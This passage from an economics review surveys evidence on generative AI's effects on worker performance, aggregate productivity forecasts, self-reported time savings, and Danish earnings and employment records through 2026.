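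Learning probably also depends on how people use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI, then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored higher that day, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The support assistant fell somewhere between these uses, because agents could copy its replies but also immediately saw how the customer responded.

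Among agents with less than six months on the job, the rate of leaving was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant than the usual 25%. The work may have become less unpleasant, since customers were politer and asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often. The evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on output. A person leaves only once, so the same agent can't be compared before and after getting the assistant, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

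### The writing experiment

The support study compared people with different amounts of practice at the same job. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied people who already had years of practice. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled their normal work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Participants earned $10, plus up to $14 more depending on the quality of their work.

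Between the two tasks, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which they could use on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

On the second task, the control group averaged 27 minutes and a grade of 3.8, while the group offered ChatGPT averaged 17 minutes and a grade of 4.5. These differences slightly understate the effect of using ChatGPT, since a fifth of the people offered it did not use it and some of the control group did.

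Noy and Zhang measured inequality by how well participants' grades on a first writing task predicted their grades on a second. In the control group the correlation was 0.41, so people who wrote well the first time tended to do so again. In the group with ChatGPT it was only 0.14. Participants with low grades on the first task gained one to two points and saved about ten minutes. Those with high grades saved the same time and kept their grades. Mean reversion cannot explain this, because it would have affected the control group just as much.

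Most participants barely changed ChatGPT's text. A third said they submitted it unedited, and those who edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. The extra time did not raise grades, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no better than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers also sent to the graders. The gap narrowed largely because many people handed in similar text. By contrast, some of the support agents kept part of their gains when the assistant was down.

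The tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well because they needed clear, fairly generic prose and no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their jobs, mostly because it lacked that kind of knowledge.

### Low tenure, low skill and low skill at one task

The studies sorted people by tenure, by skill at the job or by skill at a task, though summaries often say only that AI helps "novices" or "low-skilled workers". Tenure is time in the job. Skill at the job is how well a person does it as a whole, compared with others with the same tenure. Skill at a task is narrower, and a good manager may write poor press releases.

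Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the effects of tenure and skill. New agents gained more than experienced agents of similar skill, and less skilled agents gained more than highly skilled agents with similar tenure. Individual agents also gained more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

Noy and Zhang's participants averaged about ten years in their occupations, so a low grade on the first task did not mean that someone was a beginner. It did not necessarily mean they were a weak professional either, because the grade was based on one short piece of writing. The experiment is therefore evidence that ChatGPT narrows gaps in performance at a task, but it provides little evidence about new recruits.

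The difference between experience in an occupation and experience at a task matters for decisions about whom to train or hire. An experienced accountant who has to write a press release is a novice at that task and may gain a lot from AI, but little on the accounts. In METR's study, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

### When advice should stop helping novices

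Less experienced workers often gain the most, probably because experience teaches people what usually works, and a model trained on experienced people's work can supply some of that knowledge. A new support agent who is told "I can't log in" may not know which question to ask next. An AI assistant can suggest it because the question appears in thousands of earlier chats. An expert gains little from the suggestion because they already know what to ask.

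This explanation depends on the advice being good, or on the worker being able to tell when it is not. In an invented example, good advice raises a novice's output by 20% but an expert's by only 5%, because the expert would have thought of most of it anyway. Bad advice lowers output by 20% for anyone who follows it. The novice cannot tell good advice from bad and follows all of it, while the expert ignores the bad advice.

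| Share of advice that is good | Novice's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +16% | +4.5% |
| 70% | +8% | +3.5% |
| 50% | 0% | +2.5% |
| 40% | −4% | +2% |

With these numbers, the novice gains more as long as at least about 57% of the advice is good. Below that the expert gains more, and below 50% the novice would do better without AI. Compression should therefore be strongest in work with many recorded examples, a clear measure of success and stable answers. It should weaken or reverse where good advice depends on facts the model lacks, or where products change so fast that recorded answers are out of date. On the consultants' brand problem, for example, GPT-4 led many people to a wrong but persuasive answer.

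A tool could also make an expert perform worse without giving bad advice, by interrupting a routine that works.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, describe an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, a random selection of whom got access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4. They measured the revenue and profit of the businesses.

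The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference between the two effects, over 0.20 standard deviations, is more certain than either effect alone, since each comes from only part of the sample.

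Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they carried out. This fits the explanation above, because a business owner gets many plausible suggestions and must judge which ones suit their particular shop and location. A support agent who follows a poor suggestion learns within minutes that the customer's problem remains, but a shop owner who cuts prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

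The Kenyan result does not show that experience itself makes AI more useful, because Otis and colleagues sorted people by how well their businesses were doing. Business performance depends on judgement, but also on location, capital and luck. The AI's advice was similar for stronger and weaker businesses, which makes judgement a natural explanation for their different results, but the stronger businesses may have had more money to carry out good ideas.

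Other researchers expect experienced workers to gain more in some office jobs as well. Ni, Wang and colleagues cite warnings of this from Capraro and co-authors and from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, for jobs where AI adds to expertise instead of replacing it. Noy and Zhang raise the same possibility for programming. If only experts can check the code a model writes, the model makes them more valuable, but if checking takes only basic knowledge, many more people can do the job.

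### Alibaba's best agents got worse

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial much like the American support study, but with random assignment throughout. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents. All had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average, so differences between them reflect skill much more than tenure.

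The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. On average, agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what company rules allowed agents to offer.

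The table divides agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial and shows the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not they used it.

| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | no significant change | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
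| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | no significant change | −0.28 |

Part of the narrowing in the rating column may be mean reversion. Among agents in the lowest fifth who got the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. That estimate would be right if similar agents without the assistant did not improve at all. But only about 15% of chats received a rating, or roughly 33 ratings per agent in the four weeks used for the sorting, so some agents in the lowest fifth were probably just unlucky and would have improved without the assistant.

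The best agents also did worse on measures that were not used to sort them. Their customers were slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Agents handled between two and three chats at once, and when top agents used the assistant, they spent 27% more time away from each customer and took 9% longer to reply. Ni and colleagues suggest that the quicker start to each chat drew the best agents into other chats, which interrupted the continuity that had made them good.

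They also looked for signs that the best agents had received worse suggestions or trusted them too much, and found little. Top agents used the assistant in 18% of chats, against 39% for the lowest fifth. They were also hardly better at avoiding doubtful suggestions. When a suggestion's diagnosis differed from the one the agent finally recorded, agents in the top fifth were 4.2 percentage points less likely to use it, and those in the lowest fifth were 3.4 points less likely. Experts may judge business advice better than suggested replies in short, standardised chats, so the invented expert above, who ignores all bad advice, is optimistic.

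### More novices or fewer?

A tool that makes beginners more productive could lead firms to hire more of them. In the American support study, agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. If pay stays the same, beginners become better value relative to experienced agents, whose productivity rises little. Training is also expensive. Industry estimates put the cost of replacing a support agent at $10,000 to $20,000, and about 60% leave each year.

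The same results could also mean fewer openings for beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut hours depends on how many more customers would ask for help if the service got quicker. Lower turnover also reduces hiring, even if the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose a centre has 100 agents and replaces the 60 who leave each year. If the assistant cuts annual turnover from 60% to 45%, the centre needs only 45 recruits a year. If it also shrinks to 88 agents, it needs about 40, a third fewer than before, even though it made no decision about beginners in particular.

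The argument that firms will need fewer beginners is stronger for writing, because graders noticed no improvement from participants' edits. Noy and Zhang ask whether a firm will produce its advertisements with one senior manager directing ChatGPT or with ten juniors writing prompts and editing the results. They consider the question open, and their experiment could not settle it because each participant worked alone.

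Firms also need to hire beginners so that they have experts later. The support assistant learned from the chats of the company's best agents, and it will need new examples when the software changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have to pay skilled workers for the examples they provide, and one manager told them that some centres already have such workers review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones. A firm that hired fewer beginners would save money immediately but would not run short of people who can do this work until some years later.

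## From time saved on tasks to the output of the whole economy

A trial may find that support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, but support agents are a small part of the workforce. To estimate the effect on a whole country's output, economists have to add up gains that are large on some tasks and zero on others. Most use the same formula, but their forecasts differ by a factor of more than ten because they put different numbers into it.

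The forecasts use two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the same workers, machines and buildings produce more. When TFP rises, labour productivity usually rises by more, because firms also invest in extra equipment.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten:

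rise in TFP ≈ share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, and $10 of that goes on one group of tasks. If a tool cuts the cost of those tasks by 20%, the economy can produce the same things for $98. If it spends the other $2 on producing more, output rises by about 2%, which is 10% × 20%.

The theorem holds for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. A large saving can change the shares, because people may buy much more of whatever has become cheaper, and the formula is then only approximate.

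### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out his inputs one by one:

1. Tasks exposed to AI produce 19.9% of GDP. This figure relies on the exposure labels of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of GDP.
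3. AI saves 27% of labour costs on an affected task. This is the average of a 14% gain in customer support, from an early version of the American support study, and a 40% gain in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, and AI saves nothing on the rest, such as offices and machines. The saving on total cost is therefore 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%.
5. The rise in TFP is 4.6% × 15.4%, or about 0.7% over ten years. That is 0.07 percentage points a year.

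The 23% in the second step is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and is the share of vision tasks for which US firms would find AI worth its price today. Acemoglu applies it to all AI over a decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes costs will not fall for ten years and that computer vision may be a poor guide to language models.

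The third step averages figures in different units. The 14% is a rise in output per hour, equivalent to a 12% cut in time, while the 40% is a cut in time. This matters little here because the time saving affects the result less than the shares do.

### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel prefer higher values for three of the inputs. They take an exposed share of 60% from a study by Pizzinelli and co-authors, who judged exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They put the profitable share at 50%, assuming computing costs keep falling 22% a year. They average three trials, including the one with freelance programmers, to get a saving of 40%. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and changes one of them in each row.

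| Input changed | From | To | Ten-year rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Size of the labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Share of costs on which AI saves | 57% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| All except the share of costs | | | 6.8% |

The size of the saving that the trials measure matters less than how much of the economy AI reaches. Even if AI did all the labour in the affected tasks at no cost, Acemoglu's shares would limit the rise in TFP to 0.046 × 0.57, or 2.6%. Because the two shares are multiplied together, a forecaster who assumes somewhat higher values for both gets a far larger result.

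Aghion and Bunel's own estimate, in the last row, is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Using the full range of published inputs, they get 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their 60% exposure figure is a share of tasks, not of GDP, though they think the difference is minor. It also relies on a much looser definition of exposure than the halving test. The 40% saving was measured on tasks that suited AI well, and is unlikely to apply to all the extra tasks this definition includes.

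They also estimate AI's effect without task data, by comparing it with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the computer and internet boom in the United States. If AI has a similar effect, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual growth. The estimate depends entirely on the comparison, and nobody can check it until the decade is over.

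### The OECD's estimates

In the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) use Acemoglu's method and almost the same saving per task, 30%, which is the average of the three most precise trial results. They replace his 23% with a projection of the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034, based on how quickly firms adopted electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (fast). For the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany, this gives 30% to about 60%. They also apply the 30% saving to all costs, so they don't need Acemoglu's 57% adjustment for labour's share of costs. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office sooner.

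They estimate that AI will raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and the United Kingdom, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. Finance, software and professional services, where AI can speed up 50% to 80% of tasks, make up a larger share of the American and British economies. In farming, mining and construction, AI can speed up 10% to 30% of tasks.

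Such uneven gains may limit productivity growth in the economy as a whole. If AI makes legal research cheaper but not haircuts, people spend a growing share of their income on haircuts, and industries with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, allow for it in a model of 65 US industries and still find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Their earlier paper, *Miracle or Myth*, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points.

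### An estimate from Claude conversations

In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory, two researchers at Anthropic, replaced the trial results with estimates from 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude read each transcript and estimated how long the task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the person with Claude's help. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated time saving was 80%. They weighted each task by its share of working time and of the national wage bill, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. They calculate that if everyone adopted the AI of 2025 within ten years, annual US labour productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher and TFP growth 1.1 points higher.

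That TFP figure is about fifteen times Acemoglu's, and most of the gap comes from the size of the saving on each task. Tamkin and McCrory measure gains in logarithms, so a task that people finish five times faster counts as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. A total gain of 18% over ten years then implies that the affected tasks make up about 11% of the wage bill, a little over twice his 4.6%.

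An 80% saving is hard to defend as an average for real work. The researchers acknowledge that the transcripts leave out any checking or fixing after the chat. They tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations and found a rank correlation of 0.44, close to the 0.50 for developers' own forecasts. But that test covers only the time a task takes without AI. Claude also estimated the shares of working time, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that the researchers checked these only for consistency between differently worded prompts.

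Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026. Claude does not complete every task successfully, and multiplying each time saving by the success rate reduced the gain from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for chat users and 1.0 for companies that use Claude through the API. Anthropic's economists then considered how the tasks in a job depend on one another. For example, a teacher might spend half the day preparing lessons and half giving them, and AI might make preparation five times faster. By Anthropic's formula, the teacher's output rises by a factor of 1.7 if each lesson needs its preparation (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), 2.2 in the original calculation (an elasticity of 1), and 2.5 if the teacher can easily shift towards the faster task (1.5). For the whole economy, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 points a year at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.8 at 1, and 2.2 to 2.6 at 1.5. Correcting for both success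 rates and dependent tasks gives 0.6 to 0.8, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and within the OECD's range.

The revision also reproduced the original 1.8 points from a new sample of a million conversations, but this is weak confirmation. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, and it chose that cut-off because it gave the earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given a gain of about 5 points a year.

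### New tasks and faster research

All these calculations cover work that people already do. Acemoglu says his result holds as long as AI works through cost savings on tasks. It leaves out most of what could come from new kinds of work. There is some evidence of new tasks in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers there in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024. AI chatbots had created new job tasks for 8.4% of them, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. Nobody has put a value on such tasks, so they do not yet change any forecast.

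Faster research could matter more in the long run. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which stop adding to growth once everybody has them, from inventions like the microscope, which help people make further discoveries. If AI raised productivity once by 7%, that gain would be worth more than a lasting 0.3-point increase in annual growth for over two decades, but less after that. Ten-year forecasts therefore capture little of this possible effect. Aghion and Bunel think AI will raise research output, so their 0.68 estimate may be a lower bound. They caution, however, that even if a model proposes millions of new materials, someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

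Haskel and Corrado call the usual method "task accounting" and note that published forecasts of AI's effect on labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. They instead treat AI as an innovation like earlier software, and extrapolate from recent investment in software, research and data and from its past contribution to growth. According to a summary published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, they estimate a gain of up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

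### Adding up what workers report

Economists can also work from below, with the time that workers say AI saves them. Three numbers give the total: the share of workers who use AI, the share of their hours in which they use it, and the saving for each of those hours. The FRED Blog's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that the 39.2% of US workers who used generative AI had its help for about 16% of their hours and saved about 35% of each assisted hour:

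0.392 × 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.022, or 2.2% of all work hours

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, first calculated the effect of time savings on output using their November 2024 survey. Users saved 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged across all workers, with non-users counted as zero, the saving was 1.4% of hours. Using wage data and a standard model of the economy, they converted this into a productivity gain of 1.1%, which is a one-time rise in the level of output, not a yearly rate.

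Users in 2026 saved about 5.6% of their hours, hardly more than in 2024, so nearly all the growth in total time saved since then seems to come from more people using AI. The comparison is rough because, according to the training company AI CERTs, the survey team has since changed its weighting and revised earlier figures upwards. Savings also vary widely between users. In 2024, about a fifth of weekly users and a third of daily users saved four hours or more a week, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025).

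Where workers use generative AI more, they save less time per hour of use, perhaps because lighter users keep it for the tasks it suits best. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, the full post on the same survey, reports that workers in information services used generative AI for 14% of their work hours and saved 2.6% of those hours. Workers in leisure and accommodation used it for 2.3% of their hours and saved 0.6%.

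Danish users reported saving 2.8% of their hours on average, about half the American figure, although the survey covered only exposed occupations. The Danish study counts people who use chatbots only occasionally as users, which probably explains part of the gap. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, 47% of workers had used them for work but only 8% did so daily. With encouragement, the shares were 83% and 21%. Multiplying 2.8% by the share of users gives savings across all workers in these jobs of 1.3% of hours without encouragement and 2.3% with it, similar to the American total. But the American total also covers workers in less exposed jobs, such as cooks and builders, so the Danish estimate for a whole workforce would be lower.

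Humlum and Vestergaard suggest two reasons why the 2.8% time saving is so far below the gains of 15% or more in trials. Trials concentrate on the occupations where chatbots help most, and many workers lack the training and encouragement that trial participants get. Workers reported benefits, including time saved, that were 10% to 40% greater where employers encouraged use.

These reports are hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's forecast. If AI saves 2.2% of hours and labour is 57% of costs, TFP should already be about 1.3% higher, nearly twice what he expected after ten years. AI also already assists 6.3% of hours, more than the 4.6% of GDP he expected it to affect. It seems likely both that his shares are too low and that workers overstate their savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Even if the real saving were half what workers report, the gain so far would nearly match his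 ten-year total.

### What productivity statistics show in 2026

US labour productivity has grown faster than it did before the pandemic. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Washington research group EIG, describes growth rising from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade if it lasted. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Feng (2026) reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1%. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about 0.5 points in total over that period.

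The timing is the main reason to doubt a bigger role for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

Labour productivity can also rise because firms add equipment or run their existing staff and machines harder. A San Francisco Fed series for total factor productivity (TFP) removes both effects, and it grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*. The same post reports that about 95% of the sentences in which executives link AI to productivity on earnings calls concern future gains. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* similarly finds that most of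 the apparent boom in measured labour productivity, which grew by roughly 2.5%, disappears after adjustment, and that AI exposure does not predict which industries sped up.

SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis of industry data. Industries where workers reported one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points further above its pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, and the economists did not claim that AI was the cause. Saving 1% of hours should raise output per hour by only about 1%, so most of the 2.7 points probably reflects something else about the industries that use AI heavily.

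The most optimistic reading comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the American support study. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument, made early in 2026, that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a liftoff had begun. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* that appeared in The Nightly, used provisional data to estimate growth of about 1.9% for the same year, slightly below the long-run average. A gain of the size that workers report, spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, would be a few tenths of a point a year, which is very hard to detect when estimates for a single year can differ this much.

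Investment in AI can also raise GDP without making anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this effect using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output, and the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra spending that came from higher share prices, the increase was about 0.6%.

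All of that comes from demand and would largely reverse if the boom ended. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise what the economy can supply, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

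## Earnings and hours of workers who use AI

Workers in the United States and Denmark say that AI saves them a few per cent of their working time. To find out whether this raises their pay, economists need records of both AI use and earnings for the same people, which Denmark has. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used these records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which extends the 2025 paper on Danish time savings and is the most detailed study of the question so far.

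### Danish surveys linked to pay records

In November 2024 Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations to a survey about chatbots. The occupations were teaching, software development, IT support, marketing, journalism, law, accountancy, financial advice, human resources, customer support and clerical work. Each includes at least one task that Eloundou and colleagues rate as directly exposed. The researchers drew workplaces at random and invited everyone there in the relevant occupation, so they could compare workplaces as well as individuals. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers.

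Statistics Denmark knew who each respondent was, so Humlum and Vestergaard could link the survey answers to monthly tax authority records of pay, hours and occupation. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and continue when someone changes employer.

Only about 22% of those invited completed the survey, which would bias the results if chatbot enthusiasts were more likely to reply. To check, the researchers randomly offered some people a chance at a bigger prize. The groups offered bigger prizes responded at higher rates but reported nearly the same chatbot use as the others.

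### Comparing users with non-users

About 60% of the respondents had used a chatbot at work. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users with the same occupation, age, sex and experience, and other users earned about 4% more. The same gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, so they reflect who chose to use chatbots.

Difference-in-differences removes a fixed gap of this kind. If users were 9% ahead in November 2022 and are still 9% ahead two years later, the estimated effect is zero.

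Humlum and Vestergaard's main equation is, in simplified form,

log(earnings) = α + λX + γAt + βA + error

Here α is the worker's usual pay, and X stands for occupation, age, sex and experience, whose effects can change from month to month. A is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and t is time. The γ term allows users' pay to follow its own trend, because their pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' pay before ChatGPT. The effect of interest is β, which enters only after November 2022 and takes separate values for 2023 and 2024.

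The comparison group is people who do not use chatbots and whose employers do not encourage chatbot use. The table gives the main results for workers and workplaces.

| Outcome | Who is compared | Estimated change | Larger effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Users and non-users | About zero | Above 2% |
| Total hours worked | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | Above 2% |
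| Share of workers aged 22 to 25 | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | Above a third of a percentage point |
| Monthly hiring and leaving | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | About zero | Above 0.5% of employment |

Hourly wages, hours and the chance of having a job, examined separately, also showed no change for users. The correction for users' earlier trend could hide a real gain if that trend would have faded on its own. The gain would have to be small, because the monthly estimates rule out changes in earnings above 3% even without the correction.

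The 2025 version used records only up to June 2024 and ruled out effects above 1%. The 2026 version probably has a wider margin of error because it compares users with a narrower group and estimates each year separately. Its central estimate is still zero.

### Daily users and large savings

An average could hide gains among the heaviest users, since anyone who had tried a chatbot at work counts as a user. Humlum and Vestergaard repeated the comparison for people who used chatbots daily, had started by late 2023, reported saving more than an hour on each day of use, or had taken on new AI-related tasks. They found no detectable change in earnings for any of these groups, or for users whose employers had encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained them to use it.

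They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, including software development and marketing, where workers reported the largest time savings and mostly negotiate pay locally. However, the confidence intervals for single occupations are wide, and in the 2025 version they generally ruled out only changes larger than 6%.

Recorded hours are a poor measure of how much people work. If an office worker finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour on something else, the payroll still shows a full day. Finding no effect on hours therefore means that employers did not change paid time, but workers could still have saved the time they report.

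### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

Comparing workplaces is a way to test whether employers that encourage chatbot use need fewer workers. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 6% said their employer forbade it. Where the employer had done nothing, 41% of workers had used chatbots at work and 7% used them daily. Where the employer encouraged use and provided a company chatbot and training, 93% had used them and 28% used them daily.

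The comparison is informative because similar firms made different choices about encouraging chatbot use. Firm age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Before ChatGPT, workplaces that later encouraged chatbots had also followed similar paths to those that did not.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several of the exposed Danish occupations, but their share of staff did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that if every encouraging workplace had the largest fall consistent with their estimates, adoption would explain about 0.14 percentage points (0.43 × 0.33) of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share. The calculation does not cover employers who stopped hiring young people because they expected AI to do the work later.

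### Where the saved time went

Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, about 30% on more of the same task, and fewer than 10% on more breaks or leisure. Respondents could give several answers.

Chatbots created new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers had taken no initiative, and about 17% of users whose employers had. Around a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or keeping its use within the rules, and about a quarter was fitting chatbots into existing routines. Legal professionals, for example, wrote policies on the use of AI. Chatbots also created work for people who didn't use them. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot at work reported new work, largely because their students used AI.

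The new tasks that AI creates may help explain why neither pay nor hours changed. A teacher who saves an hour on lesson plans but spends it checking for AI-written homework works as long as before, and the school has little reason to pay more.

For Europe as a whole, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found no detectable effect of AI adoption on whether workers reported that technology had added or removed tasks. This finding and the Danish one can both be right. If half of a group uses AI and 12% of the users get new tasks, only 6% of the group is affected, which is easy to miss when comparing groups. The Danish survey asked workers directly whether chatbots had given them new tasks, which can detect small changes but depends on workers identifying the cause correctly.

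### Users who changed occupation

One outcome in the pay records did change, which was hours worked in a person's latest occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, these hours rose for users relative to non-users by about 4% of a full-time job, which means that users were more likely to have recently switched occupations. The link between AI use and switching was strongest for IT support and, less clearly, for office clerks, where newcomers need no particular degree and can often choose their own tools. It was absent for teachers and accountants, who need years of prior education.

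Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Moving into better-paid occupations accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. The rest is hard to interpret because the comparison group includes people who stayed in the same job, and people often switch to earn more. A fairer comparison would be between users and non-users who switched.

It is also unclear whether chatbots helped people change occupation or people in a new occupation turned to chatbots because they had more to learn. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that both are possible. If chatbots did help, they raised pay for some users, but too few to affect the average.

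### How much of the gain reaches pay

The 2025 version of the Danish study estimates pass-through, the share of a gain that reaches pay, at 3% to 7%. This figure comes from workers' own reports rather than from the pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether chatbots had affected their earnings and, if so, by how much, and compared the answers with the time savings that the same workers reported. A pass-through of 5% means that someone who reports saving 10% of working hours also reports, on average, earning 0.5% more than someone who reports no saving. The higher end of the range applies where employers encourage chatbots.

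Both the time savings and the earnings changes are self-reported. Random errors in the estimates of time saved would make the link between the two look weaker than it is, while AI enthusiasts may exaggerate both, which would make it look stronger. Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution because the pay records are not precise enough to check a pass-through this small. The survey answers are still consistent with the records on the main point, since 97.7% of users in the 2026 version said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

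Humlum and Vestergaard cite Swedish estimates that 26% of a change in a worker's own productivity passes through to pay, as does 10% of a change in the firm's productivity. The table estimates the effect on pay by applying different pass-through rates to the 3% of hours that Danish users save on average.

| Pass-through | Implied rise in earnings | Would the pay records detect it? |
|---|---|---|
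| 100% | 3.0% | Yes |
| 26% | 0.8% | No |
| 10% | 0.3% | No |
| 5% | 0.15% | No |

The Danish null result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that users keep most of what they gain, but it is consistent with both zero and ordinary pass-through. Workers who save more than an hour on each day of use provide a stricter test. If they use chatbots every day, they save at least 12.5% of an eight-hour day, so a pass-through of 26% would raise their pay by more than 3%.

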